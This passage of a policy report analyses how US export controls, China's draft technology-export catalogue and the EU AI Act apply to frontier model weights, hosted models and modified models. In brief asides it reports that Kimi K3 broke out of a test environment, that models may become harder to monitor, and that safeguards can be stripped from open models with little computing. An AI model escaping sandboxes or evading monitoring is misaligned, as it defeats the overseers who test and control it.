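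BIS had also told companies, in three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website after the June letter.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Opponents of the order see the bill as evidence that BIS lacked that power. This evidence is fair but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

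#### The government's best arguments

In Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer defends the order. The lawyer argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. On this view, if a foreign intelligence service can use a model to break into a hospital's computers, the harm to the hospital is much the same even if the weights never left the United States.

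This is a good argument for having such a power, but a weaker argument that the existing text already grants it, because a court would ask what crossed the border or passed to the foreign person.

The government could answer that distillation makes access equivalent to release. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code, the translated version of source code that computers run. An expert can, with much effort, reconstruct something like the source from object code, yet the EAR exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay concludes that the possibility of distillation should not make a chat count as a release of the model either.

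The scale of distillation also counts against so broad an order. Even the smallest campaign that Anthropic alleged in February involved about 150,000 exchanges. Activity on that scale might justify limiting bulk access, but not requiring a licence for every foreigner who asks a model a question.

#### The grounds in the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, in the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

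Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about foreign intelligence services has a factual basis in the model's reported hacking abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. To count as "technology", the models would also have to help someone develop, produce or use controlled items, and the letter does not identify any such items. The definition of technology does include the word "models", but that wording dates back at least to 1996 and was not written with language models in mind.

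The essay also suggests that Fable 5 might fall under the exclusion for published software because so many people had it. This defence for Anthropic seems weaker than the others, since Anthropic had given those people access to the model but no copies to pass on.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Its main claim, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), was that the government had exceeded its authority under the export control statute. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left the court with little to cancel. The legal question may therefore stay open until the government tries something similar.

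### Can an answer be controlled technology?

A narrower control on the model's answers would avoid the argument about release, because a user plainly receives those answers. Rozenshtein observes that the EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyber weapon, the explanation might itself be technology, in which case giving it to a foreign person would be an export.

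Existing entries on the control list could support this. They cover "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences, and technology for developing it. They exempt work on disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks, so a rule based on them would not have to stop the defensive work that many of Fable's users were doing.

But this theory does not justify the June order, because Lutnick's letter named the two models and no category of answers. The Harvard essay adds that answers the model has not yet written can be at most "potential access", which BIS had said is not release. Mayer Brown mentions a milder reading, in which BIS wanted to address these models' offensive abilities without claiming authority over AI models in general.

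Under a control on answers, the provider would have to sort answers by subject and then by the recipient's nationality. Anthropic's filters already sort by subject, and they block dangerous requests from Americans too. A provider that blocks an answer for everyone doesn't need to know anyone's nationality, and the export rule then adds little except a penalty when the filter fails.

The EAR excludes published information, so an answer that merely repeats a public textbook needs no licence. But a provider can't easily tell which of its model's answers go beyond published information, and the model can't reliably identify them either.

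### Are weights speech?

The United States has restricted the export of code before. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Exporting the software, which included posting it on the internet, required a licence from the State Department.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 over export rules that required a license to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed and struck down the licensing scheme as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place.

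Two other cases had different outcomes. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, persuaded the Sixth Circuit in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, although the court said the government could weigh what the code does as well as what it expresses. The State Department let Philip Karn, an engineer, export Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* but not a disk containing the source code printed in it. A judge in Washington sided with the department in 1996.

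Defenders of open weights can cite these cases, but weights are harder to present as speech than source code is. The Ninth Circuit panel reasoned that programmers read source code and use it to exchange ideas, and it expressly declined to rule on object code. People do not read through a model's 120 billion weights to learn what its developer thinks. A developer could reply that researchers do study weights, and that publishing them lets other laboratories check its work.

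A 2001 ruling may be a better guide to what courts would do. The Second Circuit accepted that even code meant for machines can be speech, but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did. A court might similarly give weights some protection and still allow a narrow restriction on publishing a model with a proven dangerous ability. Requiring a licence before publishing any large model would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge, because it would resemble the scheme that Bernstein challenged.

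Free speech played a smaller part in the June dispute because Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights. Legion's complaint argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which the main sanctions statute exempts, but that exemption does not apply to the EAR.

### No public rule for hosted models

Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could define the technical features that worry it and put models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list for items that have no entry yet. Every developer would then know which models were controlled.

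BIS had published no such control by the end of November 2026. The rule that took effect on 19 November concerns chips and servers. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls on physical shipments, and its announcement does not mention hosted models. The same rule deleted item 4E091, so the list no longer has an entry for weights either.

The rule is still relevant to the dispute about access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that selling computing capacity is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS now regulates some of those sales by controlling the chips used to provide the capacity. If a data centre abroad begins to use exported chips for a covered Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs permission.

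WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that the 2018 act supports all of this. BIS had backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority, and the bill still had not become law. But the November rule at least starts from an object that left the United States. If a model stays on an American server, officials would have to identify something in the user's exchange with it that counts as an export.

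The rule does not prevent Commerce from sending another letter like the one in June, and a company that receives one has strong reasons to comply before contesting it.

### What the June letter reached

The order targeted the power to exclude users, but it led to the withdrawal of Mythos 5, so even Anthropic's American customers in critical infrastructure could not use the model for about two weeks.

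The letter also affected the development pipeline. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the new models just when the company needed people to fix them. Rozenshtein warns that even a control limited to weights would have this effect, and over time would make foreign researchers hard to recruit. The negotiations then produced a new filter and commitments about later releases. Officials thus gained some influence over how Anthropic modifies its models and releases their successors, although the EAR give them no direct power over either.

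This best fits the hosting view, since the order worked only because one company ran the model for everyone. The order's success also depended on no outsider having a copy, which the weights view explains.

Reddie sees this as part of a wider move from regulating artefacts, such as weights and chips, to regulating use. He points out that this makes companies gatekeepers that must monitor their users and judge their intentions while also trying to sell to them. OpenAI's experience suggests that the government may not always need an order to limit access. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, without an export letter.

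#### The cost in foreign trust

Foreign customers learned in June that the US government could cut them off from a model overnight without giving a reason. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted an expert who expected the decision to "reverberate" across the Asia-Pacific region. Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that this was one reason the government wanted a quick settlement.

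Americans were also worried. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) warned of a precedent for other developers, researchers, users and investors. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported similar concern among developers and their customers.

These are mostly predictions made during a shutdown that turned out to be short, and they do not show that many customers left. But a bank in Singapore that depended on Fable 5 now has a reason to keep a second supplier, or to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where the US government cannot switch it off. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so repeated orders of this kind could push customers towards the developers that American officials want them to avoid.

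The way the government acted probably did as much damage as the restriction. Customers can plan for a published rule about models with certain abilities more easily than for a secret letter to one company, particularly a company that the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk in February. Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of singling Anthropic out, and argues that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat publicly.

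### Other countries' lists and the remaining chokepoints

An American control binds foreign companies only if they depend on something American. To control an item more widely, governments usually work through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of dual-use goods and technology. Each member applies the lists through its own laws.

Wassenaar would be a slow way to control weights. Its members decide by consensus and include Russia, which could block a new entry, while China is not a member. The lists also exempt technology and software in the public domain, so they don't cover open weights, for much the same reason that the EAR doesn't. The idea of a deemed export also fits poorly with European Union rules, which depend mainly on whether software or technology leaves the EU, not on the nationality of a person inside it.

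Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. The American experience suggests where those might be. Before a developer publishes a model, a government has only one company and one file to control, although the United States can regulate only developers within its reach, and its rules must survive First Amendment challenges. After publication, a government can still put pressure on hosts and chip suppliers.

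Chip controls reach furthest abroad because they can slow the training of new models even in a country that ignores American rules about weights. But they cannot stop developers there from publishing the models they do train. China's government is best placed to stop Moonshot or Alibaba from publishing the weights of a new model.

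## China's draft export controls on weights and training know-how

In October 2026 China's government proposed a licensing system that would give it a formal say over such releases. Announcement No. 48, which the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published on 16 October, would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. Exporters need a licence for restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide from a Beijing law firm, counts six prohibited and 17 restricted entries in AI.

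The catalogue dates from 2001. ChinaTalk explains that in recent years the government has mostly used it for technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth and battery material processing. The government added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its American assets, according to The Straits Times.

### The draft catalogue and the registration duty

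The new entries have no legal force yet. The ministries took comments until 15 November. On 20 November, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin, still described the entries as a proposal. No final version seems to have appeared by the end of the month.

The final text may well be narrower than the draft. The Ministry of Commerce published an earlier draft of the catalogue in late 2022, then cut some entries and narrowed others in response to industry comments before publishing the final version in December 2023 (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024, *因时而变*).

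A separate duty to register exports has applied since 16 October and will last until the revised catalogue takes effect. It covers all 40 technologies, including exports that a company had begun but not finished by that date. 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report on the announcement, lists the occasions for registering. A company must register before it

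- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- comes under a foreign owner or controller, if it holds the technology;
- does anything else that the ministry later specifies.

The exporter reports the technology's sender and recipient, the destination, the intended use and the expected value. National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) stresses that registration is a filing, not an approval, and that companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

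ChinaTalk says it knows of no earlier revision in which the ministry attached a registration requirement to a draft, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license. The form supports this interpretation because it covers exports made without a contract. Those would include open releases, which have no buyer.

### Weights and know-how in one entry

One restricted entry covers the core technology of frontier models: the weights, key checkpoints, the underlying source code, the architecture, and techniques for optimising training and speeding up inference (running the finished model).

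The abandoned American entry 4E091 controlled weights. Under the Chinese draft, a company that taught a foreign partner its training methods would need a licence even if it sent no weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check for such transfers, because supplying one component can count as an export even without a complete model.

The draft therefore covers part of the development pipeline as well as the weights. An ordinary open release leaves most of the know-how with the developer, so officials could allow the release and still restrict the knowledge that helps to build the next model. The know-how would be harder to control than the weights, just as it is harder to protect from theft.

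Two other entries would restrict models based on their training data. The first entry would ban exports of models that provide services after training on China's "core data". Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, describes this as data whose leak could gravely threaten political security, the economy or social order. The second entry would require an export licence for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive category.

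A company could fall under these entries without sending any data abroad, for example if it trained a model in China on restricted industrial records and gave a foreign customer only the weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal say the company would still have to check the entry. It could claim an exception if important data made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total, that data had not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field, the company had taken precautions, and the model did not reproduce the data. Data that anyone can lawfully obtain is also exempt.

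### The three triggers for a frontier model

A model falls under the frontier-model entry if it meets any one of three thresholds: 10^26 FLOP of computing, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on certain public rankings at the time of export.

#### Computing

No released Chinese model had reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP as of 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. Many Chinese developers are short of chips, so they limit compute by building models with few active parameters.

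Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, to judge by its name, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train a model of this design on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold:

10^26 / (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 1.75 × 10^14

That is more than two and a half times the 67 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a large training run. A developer that did get close could use fewer active parameters or stop training sooner. It might also start from an existing model, if the final rule doesn't count the computing used to train that model.

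#### Size

The size test would have more immediate effect. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen3.8-Max and the Qwen model mentioned above. DeepSeek and Z.ai have stayed below the limit, but both have models near or above one trillion. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

A developer could stay under the limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, and would probably lose little. It could also distil a larger model into one below the limit, though the smaller model might know less. Quantising the larger model wouldn't help, because that shrinks the file without reducing the number of parameters.

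#### Rank

The ranking test is much vaguer. It refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms in China and abroad without naming any. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, so a fairly weak model could qualify by being popular. Kimi K3 was in the top ten of Artificial Analysis' index in the summer, and Colville notes that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash led OpenRouter's usage ranking in October.

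A developer might avoid this test by timing the release of its weights. A new model has no public rank until outsiders have tried it, so a company that published the weights on the first day could argue that the test didn't yet apply. A company that began with a hosted service could wait for newer models to push its own out of the top ten before releasing the weights, as they had nearly done to Kimi K3 by mid-September. But officials could probably counter either tactic by picking a different ranking, since the draft allows so many.

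The tests do not apply to technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay exempt despite the model's size. A first release after the catalogue becomes final would need a licence, because the weights are not yet public when the developer uploads them. This gives companies a reason to publish large models before then.

### Six routes abroad for the same model

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a three-trillion-parameter model and has not published it. The table shows how the draft and the commerce ministry's explanation of it seem to treat six routes abroad. The last column gives the position of a comparable American model at the end of November 2026.

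| Route | China, if the draft becomes final | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign customers use an API on servers in China (or, for the American model, in the United States) | Free | Normally free, but the June letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 required a licence |
| A foreign company licenses the weights | Restricted; needs an export licence | No list entry for weights, though Commerce can require a licence by letter |
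| The developer installs the model on a customer's foreign servers | Restricted; needs an export licence | No list entry for weights, though Commerce can require a licence by letter |
| The developer runs the model on its own foreign servers | Restricted, but may get an automatic licence | No list entry for weights, though Commerce can require a licence by letter |
| The developer publishes the weights | Restricted, with an automatic licence; free once public | Free, because export rules exclude published weights |
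| A foreign company buys the developer | Probably restricted; the duty to register already applies | No list entry for weights; a federal committee can review the purchase |

The Chinese column follows a principle from the ministry's published answers, which the technology site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The core question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Under that test, API access is not an export, which Anthropic's defenders also argued in June.

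Chinese officials had considered broader restrictions than those in the draft. In July, 世界新聞網's *中國擬限制海外取得尖端AI模型 防關鍵技術外流* relayed a Reuters report that officials had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, including closed ones. The draft would not restrict ordinary access to closed models.

#### Licences for weights and foreign servers

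A company that wants to license restricted weights abroad would have to obtain a letter of intent before serious negotiations, and then an export licence. It would need both even if it kept the intellectual property, because the customer could still run the model independently.

Moving the model to the company's own servers in Singapore would also be an export, even if only its own staff could access the file. The ministry considers the risk there easier to control, so an automatic licence may be available. National Law Review warns that calling the product an API service doesn't rule out an export, because the company may first have moved the weights abroad to provide it.

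The ministry would also exempt "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices, but it has not defined the term. Colville suggests that it could include quantised models on laptops or self-contained servers. The three-trillion-parameter model would take up 1.5 terabytes at four bits per parameter, so it would hardly count as lightweight in the ordinary sense. But if officials accepted large servers as devices, the exemption could remove much of what the rule on customers' foreign servers would otherwise cover.

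#### Selling the company

A buyer who acquires the developer gets the weights, the know-how and the staff together. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities forced the companies to undo the deal after a security review. In ChinaTalk's view, the draft rules would let officials apply export controls to similar deals, even if the developer had moved its headquarters abroad. A small foreign investment would not by itself require registration if it left ownership and actual control unchanged.

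#### Easier to publish than to sell

Under these rules, a company could find it easier to release a model's weights openly than to sell them privately to one customer, because an open release gets an automatic licence while a private sale needs a full one. After an open release, any foreign company can host the model without the Chinese government's permission.

This design makes more sense if officials want Chinese models to spread, with advance notice of each release, than if they mainly want to keep weights in China. A developer that prefers not to publish its weights has a reason to serve foreign customers from China instead, where it can still cut off their access. National Law Review says foreign companies may find such a service easier to obtain than the weights, but advises them to plan for losing access.

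The United States has the opposite pattern, since it has left open release alone and restricted a hosted service.

### The Chinese releases of November 2026

By mid-November several Chinese companies had become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg on 17 November that Alibaba had launched the latest version of its flagship model, Qwen, without publishing the weights. Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

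Their article presents these changes as following the draft, but it quotes no company that gave the draft as its reason. The draft explains the reduced hacking abilities better than it explains Alibaba's decision. It lists as prohibited AI that generates malicious code and evades defences well enough to attack critical infrastructure. Colville's summary adds escaping from sandboxes, which are closed environments for testing software. Developers could not get automatic licences for prohibited technology, so they would have good reason to keep their models well short of those abilities. Kimi K3 had already broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

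Under the draft, open releases of restricted models would qualify for automatic licences, so Alibaba would not have to keep its model closed unless the model had prohibited abilities. Alibaba may have feared that it did, expected the final rules to be stricter, or wanted customers to pay for the model. Meta closed its own flagship model in April without any export rule of this kind.

The announcement is also unlikely to be the sole cause because only 32 days passed between the draft and the Bloomberg article. Even the much smaller Olmo 3 took 56 days to train. A company could have used further training to weaken a finished model's hacking skills in that time, but if it removed the relevant material before pretraining, it must have decided to do so before the announcement. Z.ai had carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities before it published GLM-5.3's weights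 in August.

Developers had other reasons for caution. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models would soon be able to do real harm through their hacking abilities, and later through their biological ones. China's economic planning agency was speeding up new safety standards.

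However, large companies knew what officials were thinking well before October. Some had attended the July meetings, and the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft. Government pressure probably influenced the new models' hacking abilities, but more through months of consultation than through the announcement.

Open releases also continued. In late November China Telecom published the weights of Xing4.1-Preview, which it had pretrained on 8,192 Huawei chips, according to unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026). The model has 285 billion parameters, about a seventh of the size that would require a licence, so its release is weak evidence about what will happen to the largest models.

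### Light paperwork or a means to stop releases

The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country. Its main stated reason is to keep AI safe and under human control, in particular to stop criminals and hostile groups from using AI-written malicious code against infrastructure, military or government systems. It also says it wants to encourage open source, and promises easier treatment for exports that support cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

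The safety reason fits the entries on hacking well. It fits the frontier-model entry less well, because a high rank for usage or training efficiency is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. A model's dangerous abilities remain after that point, so the promise makes more sense as a way to protect a technological lead. ChinaTalk likewise places the frontier-model entry among those that mainly protect intellectual property, although it notes that Xi Jinping treats such protection as part of national security.

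If the ministry grants licences automatically, as it has promised, developers of open models will need to do little more than file a form. It describes the process as nearly immediate. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a report from a state broadcaster's social media account that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases and foreign licensing within a week of the announcement. DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a system for running models more efficiently, on 20 October. Colville argues that it could fall under the entry as inference technology for a top-ranked model, so its publication suggests that officials were not trying to stop such releases.

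Colville thinks officials care more about monitoring releases than obstructing them, but he warns that the system would also let them delay or block releases. China has an established procedure for automatic licences for goods, with approval usually taking ten working days, but it has none for technology. A developer that didn't qualify for an automatic licence would have to apply for an ordinary one, and the ministry disrupted world supplies of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary licences slowly.

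Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, written two months before the draft catalogue, argues that Beijing could already stop a release by legal or other means, and that it evidently considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thought threats to China's own computer systems might change that judgment. The draft would add advance notice of each large release and a regular procedure for holding one back.

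For now the evidence favours the lighter reading, though it is mostly official promises and one state-media account from a period when the ministries were asking companies for comments. Officials who later want to discourage a release may be able to do so by delaying their answer, since a model could lose much of its appeal during a two-month wait.

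## Laws that regulate the developer or the release process

China's draft would require a licence to export a model. Other rules apply earlier, when a company plans a training run, or cover the company regardless of what it is training. The choice matters because officials can still reach a company as it makes new models, whereas a release happens once and people can copy the file indefinitely.

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models by placing duties on the "provider", roughly the organisation that develops a model and puts it on the European market under its own name. To apply the Act, officials have to decide what counts as a separate model and who is responsible for a model that several organisations have worked on. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it decides both questions. The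 guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

### One model from pretraining to retirement

Under the guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run. Whatever the provider later does to the model, before or after release, it remains the same model. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, stresses that the provider's own fine-tuning never creates a new model, however much computing it takes. On this reading, DeepSeek's R1 and V3.2 are later stages of V3, while V4 is a new model because it needed a new pretraining run.

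The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, and the Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They must keep assessing and reducing the risks, protect the model and its hardware from attackers, and report serious incidents.

These duties can begin before the model exists. A developer has to estimate the training compute before it starts pretraining, and notify the Commission within two weeks if it expects to pass 10^25 FLOP. The developer of the earlier example model, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, would therefore have to give notice at the planning stage, but would not have to wait for permission.

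A provider can argue that its model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class because it is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission says that this standard will rise as models improve. A rising standard suits a law aimed at the most advanced models, but it is a poor fit for dangers that depend on a fixed level of ability, such as helping to write an exploit.

Of the rules in this section, the life-cycle test comes closest to the pipeline view because it covers the developer's work through successive versions, but it applies to one base model at a time. It also requires the developer of an open-weight model to keep assessing risks for as long as the model is in use, even though the developer can't change the copies or see who is using them.

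#### Open releases under the Act

Uploading a model to a repository or offering it through an API counts as placing it on the market, and in both cases the developer is the provider. A repository such as Hugging Face doesn't become a provider by storing the file.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. It also requires a licence without limits based on the number of users. Llama 4 would not qualify because of its 700-million-user clause, and neither would Kimi K3, because its licence requires large hosts to negotiate a separate agreement.

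### When someone else changes the model

The Commission uses a compute test to decide when an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the result:

computing used for the modification > computing used for the original / 3

If the original model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. In the earlier example, with 50 billion active parameters, a modifier would have to train the model on more than 22 trillion additional tokens to cross it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third test and says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

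If the original developer has kept the figure secret and the modifier can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead: a third of 10^25 (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other models. In the example, the developer's secrecy would halve the amount of computing an outsider could use before taking on a provider's duties.

Those duties cover only the modification. A company that trains a model further on medical records must document those records, but it need not reconstruct how the original developer trained the model. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, a modifier that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for the new version.

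The test applies only when an outsider makes the change, and with hosted models it can be unclear who made it. A customer may supply the examples for fine-tuning while the provider runs the training and keeps the result. A footnote in the European Commission guidelines says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model, so who holds the weights can matter even under a law built around the provider's continuing work.

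#### What one third measures

The table shows how the test would apply to the further training described earlier if an outsider had done it. Epoch AI estimated the shares and scores for the DeepSeek and Kimi models.

| Further training | Share of the original computing | Gain in index score | Would an outsider become the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the example model on a billion tokens | 0.0015% | No estimate | No |
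| DeepSeek-V3 to R1 (May 2025) | 21% | 9.1 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 27% | 13.4 | No |
| Kimi K2 to K2 Thinking | 40% | 5.0 | Yes |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | 93% | 7.6 | Yes |

The largest measured gain is below the threshold, while the smallest is above it. Four measurements are too few to say how often this happens, but computing is evidently only a rough guide to how much a model has changed. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and expects more to reach it as people spend more on them.

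Cursor probably counts as the provider of Composer 2 in Europe, since its figures imply that it added about three times as much computing as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. It would then have to document its additions, even though it didn't make the base model.

Gomes worries more about the opposite case and calls it a regulatory blind spot. The most dangerous modifications fall far below the threshold because removing a model's safeguards takes almost no computing. The fine-tuning run in the first row uses about 1/22,000 of the computing needed to cross the threshold, and quantisation involves no training.

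That is true of the person who makes the change, but the original provider may still be responsible for it. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will affect a model's risks. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Since people are known to strip safeguards from open models, a developer with a systemic-risk model ought to assess it without its safeguards before publishing it. A developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has no equivalent duty unless the Commission designates the model individually. Gomes would also use product liability law against companies that put modified models into products, which would work better against businesses than against criminals.

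Distillation is harder to account for when measuring training compute. A developer must count the compute it uses to generate private training text, including text it discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. If a company uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate a teacher's outputs and train a student on them, only that amount counts, even if the teacher took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The student is therefore well under the systemic-risk threshold, however much ability it gained from the teacher. Failed experiments also don't count if they contributed only lessons that people learned from them. The guidelines therefore leave out some of the know-how that supporters of the pipeline view consider most valuable.

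#### Why legislators still count FLOP

CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains the appeal of thresholds based on training compute. Officials can define and measure training compute fairly easily, and it correlates strongly with ability for models of a given type. A high threshold also spares small developers, who can't afford training runs that large.

But these advantages depend on developers continuing to improve models mainly through larger pretraining runs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that pretraining made development relatively visible, predictable and centralised, because regulators could follow the chips and energy it required. As companies move their computing to post-training, officials can learn less from the size of the pretraining run.

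Ansari lists four ways around a training threshold, drawn from work by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and using more computing when the model runs. European officials would catch some of these, since a provider has to count the computing used to produce any existing weights it builds on. They would miss the extra computing when the model runs, because no duty applies to it.

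### Recall and its limits

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about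 reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

Officials could not answer most of those questions from a weights file. They need the company's records and staff, and the law reaches parts of the pipeline that outsiders never see. It is less certain whether officials can rely on what they receive. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three European organisations and several supporters complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results.

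A recall would work on a hosted model, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. Recalling an open-weight model would remove it only from the provider's own page and service, and would not affect the copies people already have.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. One of their reasons is that some dangers, such as sabotage by an employee, can arise before the company has finished a model. A company-based law can require good security, competent testing and protection for whistleblowers without anyone having to decide whether the latest version of a model counts as new under the law.

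Europe already has some rules that regulate the developer. Developers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the code's commitment to assign four responsibilities for risk: overseeing it, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The provider must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work. This commitment applies to the provider's internal organisation, though the provider comes under the code because it has a covered model.

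#### The American state laws

Three American states have passed laws that require developers to have safety frameworks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by ARI, a group that campaigns for federal AI rules. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 is a similar law. The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's rules for models with systemic risk.

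| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer whose model took more than 10^26 FLOP; the fullest duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | A developer above the same computing and revenue lines | A model that took more than 10^25 FLOP, or that the Commission designates |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report on each new model | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life |
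| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law applies to a developer because of a training run it has carried out, and the developer's revenue determines how much the law requires. A large developer must also explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from theft. This duty covers control over who can obtain the weights, but it ends for any weights the developer publishes.

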